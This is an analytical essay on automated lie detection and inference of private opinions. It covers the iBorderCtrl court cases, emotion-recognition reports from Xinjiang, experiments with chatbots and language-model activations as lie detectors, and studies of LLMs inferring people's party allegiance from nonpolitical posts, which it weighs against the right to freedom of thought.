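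At the hearing, the agency argued that EU research programmes deliberately protect participants from competitors, and that remarks taken out of context could put pressure on the researchers and jeopardise the product. Its lawyer also said that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary", according to a press release from Breyer's office that Statewatch (2021) republished. The presiding judge, who had read the documents, observed that they dealt with matters such as people's ethnic characteristics. He asked whether it would not be in the agency's own interest to show that it had nothing to hide.

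The EU General Court, in *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), gave each side part of what it wanted:

| Documents | Ruling of December 2021 |
|---|---|
| Papers on the project's authorisation | The agency had wrongly failed to decide on this part of the request |
| Details of the ethics adviser | The agency was wrong to refuse full access |
| First ethics report; report on profiling and stigma; legal and ethical review; analysis of requirements; system design | The agency was wrong to refuse even partial access |
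| Specifications of data collection devices; two publicity plans | The agency had to release more than it had |
| Quality plan; two progress reports; two annual reports | The agency could keep all of these secret |

The judges ruled that the public could see discussion of issues that would arise with any border lie detector, because it was not a trade secret. Assessments of this particular system's legal and ethical problems, or of its makers' solutions, could stay confidential because they might reveal the makers' know-how. The judges left the agency to decide which passages could be withheld.

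The agency then released a large number of heavily redacted documents. According to Breyer, the redacted parts include the consortium's treatment of false positives and false negatives, the risk of stigmatising groups, and the safeguards against both. Outsiders can therefore read the project advisers' views on lie detection in general, but not their criticisms of the product that officers used on volunteers at the border.

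EU law would still have required disclosure if the public interest in it outweighed the commercial harm. The General Court accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and deserves public money. But it held that this debate could be based on the project's published results, because iBorderCtrl was only research and its participants had to publish their findings. That reasoning holds only if the results contain the information the public needs. If the commissioner's answers were as Breyer describes them, nobody had calculated the error rates from the border, so no publication could include them. The Commission has said that independent experts confirmed the project's scientific assumptions, but it refused to release their evaluation. According to Breyer, the only published assessments came from Manchester Metropolitan University, whose scientists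 patented the system and sell it.

The agency had released a publicity plan with passages blacked out, which Breyer managed to make legible. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) reports that the consortium wrote that "legal reforms may be necessary" before border authorities could use its results, and proposed to approach legislators, ministries and police. The consortium also worried that a controversial public debate could hamper the policies it needed. The plan weakens the argument that debate could wait because the project was only research, since the consortium was already preparing to seek changes to the law. Researchers often promise to promote their work, however, and telling lawmakers about it is not sinister in itself. Breyer put the full text online before the court had ruled. The judges held that he should have waited and, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary,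 made him pay the extra costs he had caused.

Breyer appealed, and on 7 September 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled against him. According to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, the judges still found two mistakes in the General Court's ruling. It had counted the right of EU institutions and governments to see project results as a safeguard for the public, although what they see remains confidential. It had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice held that a duty to obey the law does not create a presumption that someone has obeyed it, so it cannot justify refusing documents to people who want to check. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the General Court had offered both points only as additional reasons.

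The campaign group ARTICLE 19, which supported Breyer, still found some gains in the judgment. Agencies may withhold the "tools and technologies" developed in a project but not everything about it, results are not automatically trade secrets, and the public can ask for documents while research is still going on. Future applicants may therefore get more than Breyer did, but the courts allowed a detector's makers to protect the details needed to test it.

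Research of this kind continued after iBorderCtrl ended. The EU gave about €8 million to a project called TRESSPASS, which combined advance information about travellers with observation of their behaviour at the airport. Its website included the question of whether the project was examining lie detectors, with the answer "Yes, in the general sense." The EU's AI Act now classes border lie detectors as high-risk, so they are allowed under certain conditions.

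### Xinjiang and Hefei

Much less is on the public record about face reading by police in China. In *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021), Jane Wakefield of the BBC reported on a software engineer who said he had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live. He said police placed the camera three metres from the detainee, and some stations used restraint chairs. By his account, the software analysed tiny changes in facial expression and skin pores, then drew a pie chart with a red segment for a negative or anxious state of mind.

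The engineer showed the BBC five photographs of Uyghur detainees on whom he said police had tested the system. The BBC withheld his name for his safety and did not identify the company, so outsiders cannot check his account against contracts or technical documents. The Chinese embassy in London did not address the allegations directly, but said China guarantees the rights of all ethnic groups in Xinjiang. The report is serious testimony from someone who claims first-hand knowledge, but it does not establish how many stations had the cameras or what police did with the charts.

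As with the polygraph, an accurate reading of anxiety would not be evidence of guilt, and almost anyone whom police have fastened into a chair is anxious. If officers treat the red segment as a sign of guilt, they are treating anxiety caused by the interrogation as evidence against the detainee. Detainees also cannot decline the test, as the volunteers at the EU's borders could.

On 1 July 2022, the anniversary of the Communist Party's founding, a state-backed artificial intelligence institute in Hefei, a city in eastern China, posted a video about its software, which it said could measure how party members responded to political education. The Times of London reported that the system used facial expressions and brain waves, and that the institute removed the post after criticism online. The post is good evidence that the institute wanted to build such a tool and thought the party would welcome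 it, but not that the tool could measure loyalty.

The institute probably had no way to test that. Researchers can tell some participants to lie about a suitcase and so know who is lying, but they cannot assign people to be loyal or disloyal. Asking party members would not help, since they have good reason to say they are loyal. The software might detect whether someone is paying attention to a political text, but then a bored loyalist would score worse than an attentive critic. Party members who knew about the test could also learn to look interested.

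## Experiments on lie detection from text

Software can detect lies more accurately than people and still make many mistakes. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled more than 200 studies and found that untrained people judge 54 per cent of statements correctly, where chance would give 50. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* recounts that people recognise 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tend to believe what they hear, a tendency psychologists call truth bias. This bias does little harm in daily life, where most statements are honest. Police officers are hardly better at detecting lies than other people.

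People's accuracy at detecting lies depends more on their method than on their experience. In their meta-analysis of automated lie detection, Loconte and colleagues note that people who score a transcript against fixed criteria, such as how much sensory detail it contains, are about 70 per cent accurate. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding reach 71 per cent, against 56 per cent for ordinary interviews. Software averages 74.4 per cent across 3,653 models, after adjustment to a test in which half the statements are lies. Because these different methods reach roughly the same accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent. Large language models had not raised that ceiling, and were slightly less accurate than older statistical methods after adjustment for differences between datasets (78.7 against 79.9 per cent).

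### Asking a chatbot who is lying

One way to automate lie detection is to ask a general-purpose chatbot whether someone is lying. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged whether people were telling the truth. The model answered as more than 19,000 invented judges. It was given audio or video recordings, not plain text, according to a university press release, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025).

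The model was most accurate when people talked about their feelings towards friends, but it was right only 57.7 per cent of the time. It classified 71.7 per cent of those statements as true. In interrogations about cheating, by contrast, it classified more than three-quarters of the interviewees as lying. On one set of interviews, where people score above 70 per cent, its accuracy fell to 15.9 per cent when the share of liars was realistic.

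That is far worse than guessing, which gets half the answers right. It can happen because overall accuracy depends on how many of the people are liars:

accuracy = (share of liars × share of lies recognised) + (share of honest people × share of truths recognised)

In one of the 12 studies, the model correctly identified 85.8 per cent of lies and 19.5 per cent of truths. If half the speakers lie, those rates give an accuracy of 53 per cent, about the same as guessing. If one in ten lies, accuracy falls to 26 per cent, because most speakers are honest and the model labels most honest speakers as liars. To score 15.9 per cent on a mostly honest group, a model with this bias must have labelled fewer than one in six of the honest people as truthful.

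Reversing every verdict would raise accuracy from 15.9 to 84.1 per cent, but if one in ten people lied, calling everybody honest would be 90 per cent accurate. In the study where the model labelled 85.8 per cent of liars as lying, it also labelled 80.5 per cent of honest speakers as lying. A verdict of lying therefore multiplied the odds that someone was lying by only 1.07 (85.8 ÷ 80.5), compared with five in the National Research Council's polygraph example.

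Other chatbots have the opposite bias, towards judging statements true. Markowitz and Hancock, in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that language models called 67 to 99 per cent of statements true, while people called 59 to 64 per cent true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) tested newer models that work through a problem before answering. These judged fewer statements true than other models did, but still more than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, recognised truths well but lies poorly. Such a model would appear very accurate in a mostly honest workforce, because it would clear nearly everyone, including the liars. An employer who switched chatbots might accuse far more people, even if the questions stayed the same.

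### Reading a language model's activations

A language model may hold information that it doesn't use when answering a question. As it processes a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. These intermediate numbers, called activations, reflect much of the information the model has extracted from the text. In the August blog post *Lie detection and language models*, Philosophy bear (2026) used activations to look for lies.

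The statements came from Miami University's deception database. Its creators recruited 80 people, divided equally between Black and white men and women, and asked each to talk about one person they liked and one they disliked. Everyone spoke both honestly and dishonestly about each:

| | About someone the speaker likes | About someone the speaker dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive statement | True | Lie |
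| Negative statement | Lie | True |

People who watched the videos guessed right 51.8 per cent of the time. Philosophy bear used only the transcripts, and ran them through Ministral-3-8B, a small model trained to predict the next word but not to answer questions. The middle layer produces 4,096 activations per word. Philosophy bear averaged these over each statement and used the averages to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each number a weight and adds them up into a score. Philosophy bear trained it on seven-eighths of the speakers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every speaker had been in a test group. For comparison, a second classifier used only word frequencies.

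| Information available | Classifier using activations | Classifier using word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One statement | 74.8% | 67.3% |
| Two statements by one speaker, exactly one of them a lie | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| The same, plus a labelled truth and a labelled lie by that speaker | 94.3% | 85.4% |

The first result is no better than the supposed ceiling. The higher ones come from extra information, and much of the rise to 87.4 per cent may come from the format of the test. Choosing the likelier lie from a pair is easier than judging one statement, because the classifier needs no threshold and knows that one of the two is false. If the scores of truths and lies follow bell curves of equal width, then

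accuracy on single statements = Φ(d ÷ 2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where d is the distance between the average truth and the average lie in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An accuracy of 74.8 per cent on single statements implies a d of about 1.34, and therefore about 83 per cent on pairs. The remaining four points or so may reflect the benefit of comparing a speaker with himself or herself, but with only 159 pairs they could also be chance.

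Philosophy bear also gave the pairs to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger model, and asked it directly. It got 69.2 per cent right, which by the same formulas is equivalent to about 64 per cent on single statements. That is well above human performance but below the accuracy of the regression on the small model's activations. Newer chatbots can evidently do better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different material.

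### Liking and disliking

Philosophy bear concluded that the classifier mainly detected how speakers felt about the person they described, and only indirectly whether they were lying. The pattern that separated true from false praise did not separate true from false criticism, and the patterns for praise and criticism were unrelated or even slightly opposed. If the classifier had detected lying itself, the same pattern should have worked for both, whereas a detector of feelings should produce opposite patterns, because false praise hides dislike and false criticism hides liking.

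The method behind the 94.3 per cent figure uses this reversal. To judge two positive statements, the program subtracts the activations of the same speaker's true negative statement from those of the speaker's negative lie, with both labels given. It then measures how far the difference between the activations of the two positive statements points in the same direction. The regression gave this measurement a negative weight, as expected if the activations track feelings.

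This step may also have leaked the answers, meaning that the classifier received information about them by a route that would not exist in real use. Suppose someone criticises a flatmate and the label marks the criticism as a lie. The speaker must then like the flatmate, so any praise of the same flatmate is true. A program that recognised the flatmate in both statements could get the answer right without detecting any sign of lying in the wording. Philosophy bear tried to use the activations to match statements about the same person, and succeeded for 21 of 79 speakers, when chance would give about 26. That makes widespread leakage less likely, but a few telling details could still have helped the classifier with particular speakers. Philosophy bear calls the result provisional.

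The dataset was also too small to show whether the method works equally well across gender and race. The classifier got 74 of 80 pairs right for women and 65 of 79 for men. By race, it got 73 of 79 right for white speakers and 66 of 80 for Black speakers. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with so few pairs, even a substantial difference could go undetected. On single statements, the classifier wrongly labelled about a quarter of the truthful ones as lies.

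A tool that detects concealed dislike could do harm even if it can't detect lies in general. An employer could ask staff to describe their managers and learn who was only pretending to like them. Philosophy bear published the work as a "fire alarm" and argued that such tools would mostly give more power to people who already have it.

### Who asks for the machine's verdict

A lie detector can also change how readily people accuse one another. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect. The researchers first asked 986 people to describe a real plan for the next weekend, then asked them without warning to describe an invented one, with a £2 bonus for a convincing lie. Removing poor answers left 1,536 statements. The researchers trained BERT, an early Google language model, to tell the true plans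 from the false. It was right 66.86 per cent of the time, and correctly classified 80.78 per cent of lies but only 52.94 per cent of truths.

Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus, and they earned 50p for a correct answer. The researchers split them into four groups of 510. The first group judged without the machine, and the second always saw its verdict. The third could buy the verdict for 5p. The fourth received the same offer, but those who accepted were told that the verdict was unavailable and got their money back.

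Without the machine, people were right 46.47 per cent of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing. They accused only 19 per cent of writers of lying. About a third of those who could ask for the machine's verdict did so, and they tended to think the machine was better at detecting lies than the average person or than themselves. How guilty people expected to feel about a false accusation made no clear difference to whether they asked.

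People who asked for the verdict and received it accused 58 per cent of writers. Greater suspicion among those who asked seems to explain little of this, because when verdicts were blocked, people who had asked accused 28 per cent of writers, compared with 21 per cent among those who had not. The difference was largest when the machine had classified a statement as a lie. Of the people who had requested the verdict, 85 per cent then made an accusation, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw it without asking.

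The researchers suggest that people who would never have asked for the verdict ignore it, and their other figures fit this explanation. If 31 per cent of people follow the verdict as closely as the buyers did and the rest accuse at their usual rate of about 20 per cent, then 40 per cent of everyone shown a "lie" verdict should make an accusation, which is the rate the researchers observed.

More accusations are not necessarily worse, since half the writers had lied. The published percentages imply these numbers:

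| | Accusations | Liars accused | Honest writers accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Verdict available for 5p | 162 | 83 | 79 |
| Verdict always shown | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Machine's own verdicts | 326 | 206 | 120 |

When everybody saw the machine's verdict, judges caught more than twice as many liars as people without the machine and accused only three more honest writers. This is the experiment's best evidence for using such a tool. Because people were reluctant to accuse, they also accused half as many honest writers as the machine alone would have, though they caught fewer than half as many liars. But the balance of correct and false accusations depends on the share of writers who lie. If 50 of 1,000 writers had lied, the same rates would produce about 18 correct accusations and 227 false ones.

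### When the machine looks certain

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025; published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026) reports an experiment in which people appeared to resist the verdicts of an AI lie detector. The study analysed the answers of 373 people, who each read ten accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. The lies were false details within largely true stories. Beside each account, a slider showed the AI's verdict, from −50 for a certain lie to +50 for a certain truth. Participants gave their own verdict on an identical slider.

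The researchers used a fictitious detector and made up its verdicts, which were right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent for others. They told participants which accuracy to expect. This let them vary the machine's apparent skill and certainty separately.

People followed the accurate machine more closely than the inaccurate one. But the more confident the machine's verdict, the further people's own ratings were from it, especially when the verdict was "lie". Participants who believed they were better than the machine at spotting lies also deviated more from its verdicts. The researchers suggest that this overconfidence explains part of the resistance, and that people also hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation has negative social consequences.

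With the 89 per cent machine, people's ratings scored 0.76 on the accuracy index used in the polygraph studies, while the machine's own scored 0.90. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen truth receives a more trusting rating than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.5. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) mistakenly reports these scores as detection rates of 76 and 90 per cent. Under either interpretation, people made a good machine's judgments worse. With the 54 per cent machine, people scored 0.57 and the machine 0.54, a difference that could be chance.

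### Do the two experiments conflict?

Two experiments with seemingly conflicting results measured different things. Von Schenk and colleagues compared people who had a machine with people who had none, and found that the machine made people more accusatory. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues compared people's ratings with the machine's, and found that people resisted its accusations.

Accusations can rise even when many people resist the machine's verdict. When von Schenk and colleagues showed everyone the verdict, 40 per cent of people made an accusation after the machine classified a statement as a lie, twice the rate among people without a machine. The other 60 per cent still declined to accuse.

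The slider experiment points the same way once one looks at the ratings themselves. These are estimates, obtained by adding the average gap between person and machine to the midpoint of each range of machine ratings:

| Machine's verdict | Machine's rating | People's rating with the 54% machine | People's rating with the 89% machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, barely confident | −5 | +1 | +3 |
| Lie, moderately confident | −25 | −3 | −10 |
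| Lie, very confident | −45 | −6 | −19 |
| Truth, very confident | +45 | +22 | +30 |

As the accurate machine grew more confident that a statement was a lie, people also became more suspicious. The gap between their ratings and the machine's widened because its rating moved 40 points while theirs moved little more than 20. "Reject" is too strong for this average response, although some individuals reversed the machine's verdict. People also followed the machine much further when it was very confident that a statement was true than when it was equally confident that one was a lie, which fits the reluctance to accuse in the earlier experiment.

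The findings are therefore compatible, but one explanation remains untested. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate and confident a machine is can discourage them from blindly following its accusations. All their participants received this information, so the experiment had no uninformed group for comparison. The participants also could not choose whether to see the verdict, whereas in the other experiment, those who chose to see it nearly always followed it. They had less at stake too, because they received a flat fee and their answers affected nobody.

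A manager or investigator who commissions a lie detector probably resembles the participants who paid for the verdict more than those who were shown it without asking. If so, requiring a human to make the final decision may offer less protection than the average participant's caution suggests.

### From one dataset to another

An employer who buys a lie detector will use it on people and topics that were not in its training data. Fewer than a quarter of the models in the meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues were tested under these conditions. Those models scored 76.4 per cent, compared with 81.1 per cent for models tested on other statements from their training dataset.

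The loss of about five points may understate the problem, because more than 40 per cent of the reports studied fake reviews, so a "different" dataset may often have been another collection of reviews. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) used more varied material in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*. They trained FLAN-T5, a Google language model, on statements about opinions, memories and future plans, and compared several ways of dividing these between training and testing. The paper on the slider experiment cites their work as part of its evidence that such models generalise poorly to new subjects.

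The Miami database contains a stricter test of transfer, in which the speakers, setting and task stayed the same and only the tone of the statements changed, from praise to criticism. The pattern that identified lies in the praise did not identify them in the criticism. The type of lie also matters. Philosophy bear's word-frequency classifier scored 67.3 per cent on single statements from Miami, but 55 per cent on a collection in which people had mixed false details into true accounts.

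Borgese and colleagues built their archive partly to make testing across datasets easier. The archive labels which of its 387,995 statements come from the same person, so researchers can avoid putting one speaker in both the training and the test data. But 95.5 per cent of the statements are in English, and in 30 of the 41 datasets the lies are mainly complete inventions. A model could therefore do well across the whole archive and still fail on, for example, a visa applicant's statement in Turkish that is true except for one changed date.

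Models also perform poorly when the share of lies is realistic. The meta-analysis estimates that when 90 per cent of the statements belong to one class, the average model is right 83.6 per cent of the time, less than the 90 per cent it would achieve by always choosing the more common class.

### Conditions that an employer or a state could create

Narrowing the subject makes lies easier to detect, because differences between topics no longer obscure differences between truths and lies. An organisation that interviews many people can do this by asking them all the same question. It can also ask questions they have not prepared for. In one study of such interviews, cited in the paper on the slider experiment, software classified 77.3 per cent of transcripts correctly and expert judges 59.4 per cent.

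An interviewer can also obtain a comparison statement from the same person. In *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026), the interviewer asks for someone's opinion and then asks the person to play devil's advocate and argue against it. An honest person gives their real opinion first, whereas someone who lied argues for theirs only when playing devil's advocate. If people argue more fully for their real views, a liar's second answer may be fuller than the first. This technique needs no record of earlier lies, but it could expose a lawful opinion that the person was trying to keep private.

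Labelled lies like those behind the 94.3 per cent result are harder to get. An employer may have years of an employee's messages without knowing which were untrue. Philosophy bear suggests that an investigator could get someone to tell both truths and lies, for example by asking a job applicant for one true story and one invented one. But an applicant who invents a story on request has nothing to hide, so the story may sound very different from a lie told to conceal a dismissal.

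Outside an experiment, an interviewer also seldom knows that exactly one of two statements is false. When a person gives two contradictory accounts, a program could pick the likelier lie, but the false account might be an honest mistake, or both accounts might be false. If an employer compares a new statement with one known to be true, the new one may also be true, and a program that must always choose a lie would then accuse an honest person.

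An organisation that screens everyone cannot raise the proportion of liars among the people it screens. Police can come closer to the experiments' even split of liars and truth-tellers by questioning only people against whom they already have other evidence.

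## Inferring political views from ordinary posts

Software can estimate opinions that people have never stated by using what they write about other subjects. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) credits Staab and colleagues, who wrote *Beyond Memorization* (2023), with pioneering the use of language models to infer personal traits from ordinary text. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well such models can tell Republicans from Democrats, including from posts about religion, health or music.

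### The users and the prompt

The first group of users came from Debate.org, a website where two people argued for and against a proposition. Lee and colleagues used the 3,511 debaters who had named their party on the site, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. They took part in 18,602 debates between 2007 and 2018, each filed under one of 23 categories. The researchers treated all categories except "Politics" as general topics.

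Reddit users do not state a party, so the researchers inferred it from where people commented. They randomly picked 1,000 people from each of two large partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and labelled them Republican or Democrat accordingly. They included only people whose comments in those forums had an average score of zero or higher from other users' votes. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person from elsewhere on Reddit and combined each person's comments in the same forum into one text. This produced 45,960 texts by 1,992 people.

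Two language models classified the texts: GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller one from Meta. For each text, the model had to choose whether the writer's position was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It had to choose a party even when the text was about a nonpolitical subject such as fishing.

### From single texts to a person

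Lee and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 for a party = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is also called positive predictive value, and recall is also called sensitivity. The researchers averaged the scores for the two parties. If the parties are equal in size and errors are equally common in both, that average equals the share of correct answers, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0.8 means about four in five answers are correct.

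GPT-4o scored 0.647 on single texts from Debate.org and 0.624 on single texts from Reddit. It did no better than guessing on the texts where it reported the least confidence, but scored above 0.8 on those where it reported the most. The researchers therefore compared three ways of combining a person's texts.

Suppose the model labels three of someone's texts Democratic, with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and two Republican, with confidence 4 and 5. A majority vote makes this person a Democrat. A weighted average counts each Republican label as 1 and each Democratic label as 0, and multiplies it by the confidence:

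(4 + 5) ÷ (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 5) ≈ 0.69

This is above 0.5, so the person becomes a Republican. The last method takes a majority vote among only the texts with the highest confidence. Here that is the one text rated 5, so the answer is again Republican. This method was usually the most accurate, and gave these results for GPT-4o:

| A person's texts on | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
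| Politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

The "general" topics included some political text. GPT-4o had sorted the Reddit forums by their descriptions, and put Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy, climateskeptics under science and FOXNEWS under news. To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained a program to recognise political text and removed whatever it flagged in the general categories. On the half of the users reserved for this check, GPT-4o then scored 0.670 for Debate.org and 0.722 for Reddit. Some of the original Reddit result therefore probably came from open political talk, but the model still did much better than guessing after this filtering.

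The same check shows why confidence matters. If 21 guesses were each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 83 per cent of the time. In the filtered Reddit texts, a majority vote raised the score only from 0.578 to 0.613. The errors are evidently not independent, perhaps because the model guesses the same party whenever a text contains no clue. The most accurate method used, on average, only 2.4 of the 21 general texts each Reddit user had written. A few texts with clues are enough to reveal someone's political views, and people who write more are more likely to produce them.

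Older methods did somewhat worse than GPT-4o. On general topics on Reddit, the best of them scored 0.619 per person, and GPT-4o scored 0.693 in the same test. But the older methods had to learn from thousands of labelled texts, while GPT-4o needed only a prompt, so anyone with access to a chatbot can now attempt what used to take a research team.

### Why a taste reveals a party

Tastes and politics are correlated for several reasons. People tend to make friends with those who resemble them and to copy their friends' habits. Regions differ in both their politics and their way of life. A link between a party and a band may start by chance and then spread. Language models learn these associations from their training text.

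Each association is weak evidence, but several together can be strong evidence. If Democrats mention a singer twice as often as Republicans do, a mention doubles the odds that the writer is a Democrat. Three unrelated clues of this strength raise even odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89 per cent. Real clues overlap, so the gain is usually smaller.

Some subjects reveal more about a person's politics than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 when inferring political views from arguments about religion, nearly as high as from arguments about politics. It scored 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health, and lower for sports, music, fashion and films. Topics tended to reveal more if their language resembled that of political debate or if many of the people debating them also debated politics.

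Lee and colleagues looked for words that signaled a writer's politics by averaging the model's confidence over all the texts containing each word. In Reddit discussions of cars, average confidence was low for "car" and high for "Tesla". In discussions of music, it was high for "Taylor Swift", a name Democrats used much more often than Republicans. Average confidence was also high for "abortion" and "minimum wage", which both parties used about equally, so the model must have relied on what people said about them.

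Inferring someone's politics from openly political posts is different from inferring it from posts about other subjects. Someone who argues against abortion in a public debate has hidden little, so guessing their party is only a small intrusion. Someone discussing the range of an electric car has a better claim to have kept their politics private. Lee and colleagues did not measure how much of the accuracy came from each kind of inference. The filtered test comes closest to doing so, but a filter trained on text from political categories may miss an opinion expressed in passing.

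### Who gets the wrong label

The labels record party allegiance at best, which is a weak guide to a person's view on any particular issue. On Reddit they record only that other users of a partisan forum did not object to someone's comments. Five of the researchers tested this substitute by reading 50 comments and guessing which side had written each one. Individually they were right 85 per cent of the time, and by majority vote 92 per cent. But the comments came from the two partisan forums, so the test confirms that people write like partisans there but does not establish how they vote.

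Independents, socialists who reject the Democrats and people with no interest in politics were deliberately left out of the data, but the prompt would assign them all to a party. The method should be wrong more often about people who are unusual for their party, such as a Republican who loves electric cars, because it relies on what is typical. The published averages do not show how often it misclassifies such people.

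Earlier research suggests that accuracy is likely to be lower for ordinary people. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) examined programs that had reportedly identified Americans' politics with more than 90 per cent accuracy in tests on politicians and people who declared their politics in their profiles. Cohen and Ruths searched a pool of 10,000 users for those who mentioned politics without declaring a side, and found 262. The programs were about 65 per cent accurate for these users. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own study, in which everyone had either named a party or joined in a partisan forum.

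A test on less partisan people produced weaker results. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only the usernames of 1,384 people on X (formerly Twitter), and the models looked up the accounts themselves. The researchers compared the models' answers with what the people had said about themselves in a 2018 survey. The models got politics wrong more often than any other trait. When choosing between liberal, moderate and conservative, o3 was right no more than 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for the others. Some of these errors may come from the labels, because people can change their views in seven years and "moderate" covered everyone from somewhat liberal to somewhat conservative.

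Alizadeh and colleagues also created fake accounts, many of which X suspended. The models still assigned a political side to the suspended accounts, although only a name and a picture were visible. A model can therefore give a political label to someone who has posted nothing, and whoever reads the label may not know how little evidence there is for it.

When software searches for a rare opinion, most of the people it flags do not hold it. Suppose one person in 20 backs a cause, and the software correctly classifies 80 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of everyone else. More than four in five of the people it flags will not back the cause. This matters for governments that search for particular views, as the United States does among visa holders.

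### What people foresee, prevent and accept

People mostly do not know which of their remarks give them away, which makes it harder to protect themselves. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts from which a language model could infer one of eight traits. These included age, occupation and place of birth, but not political views. Participants recognised the exposed trait 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random answers. They recognised location most often (67 per cent) and occupation least often (21 per cent). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

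The researchers then told participants which trait was exposed and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28 per cent of their rewrites worked, compared with 50 per cent of ChatGPT's when it was given the same information. Most people rephrased the text, which tended to leave the clue in place. Making the text vaguer or more general worked better. For example, one text began "MBA felt right", and replacing "MBA" with "getting my degree" was enough to hide the qualification.

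Outside the experiment, nobody tells writers which trait to hide, so they probably succeed at hiding it less often. Politics may be especially hard to conceal, because the clues are spread over years of posts that a person would have to rewrite. On the other hand, the experiment used synthetic texts about strangers, and people may take more care with their own secrets.

Many people accept such inferences when they come from a service they have chosen. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 of these conclusions. They were mostly curious, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for conclusions they found both intrusive and surprising.

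Their answers changed with the recipient:

| Who would use the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools that act for the user | 2.34 |

The options did not include employers or governments. Participants were also willing to run their chat history through a researcher's program, so others may be less relaxed. Even in this group, participants rated 15 of the 215 conclusions as accurate but were uncomfortable with them. One participant objected to an inference about legal records and gender identity because the topic was sensitive "in the current political climate". Correcting the inference would not help in such a case, because it is already accurate.

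### Inference and freedom of thought

Someone with an accurate list of people's political views can refuse them jobs without giving a reason, or tailor political messages to them without their knowledge. If those views can be inferred from ordinary posts, people can no longer keep them private just by avoiding politics. Those who fear being identified also have to be careful when posting about religion, cars and music, so the chilling effect extends to nonpolitical speech.

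The technique also has legitimate uses. Lee and colleagues suggest tracing how a singer or a car brand becomes politically charged over time. Alizadeh and colleagues point out that social media companies have restricted researchers' access to data, and that models that browse the web offer another way to study public opinion. Most such research can report on groups without attaching an opinion to anyone's name.

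International law protects opinions more strongly than most other private matters. Article 18 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. It lets governments restrict how people act on a religion or belief, for example to protect public safety, but never the belief itself, even in a national emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, stated in 1993 that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts.

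In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote a report to the General Assembly on the neglected right to freedom of thought. He proposed that the right includes not having to disclose one's thoughts, not being punished for them and not having them improperly altered. He added that governments should provide conditions in which people can think freely. The report is influential but not binding, and it did not settle when inferring people's thoughts becomes unlawful.

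One view is that inferring a person's belief already interferes with the right to keep silent about it. That right protects little if an official can get the same information without asking. Inference may be worse than interrogation, because a person who is questioned knows it and can refuse to answer.

The opposing view is that only acting on the inference can interfere with the right. The person can still think anything, and nobody has forced them to speak. People also guess each other's politics all the time. Because the right is absolute, a court that counted guessing as interference could not excuse it for any reason. On this view, the right to privacy fits better, because Article 17 of the same treaty forbids only arbitrary or unlawful intrusions, so it allows justified ones.

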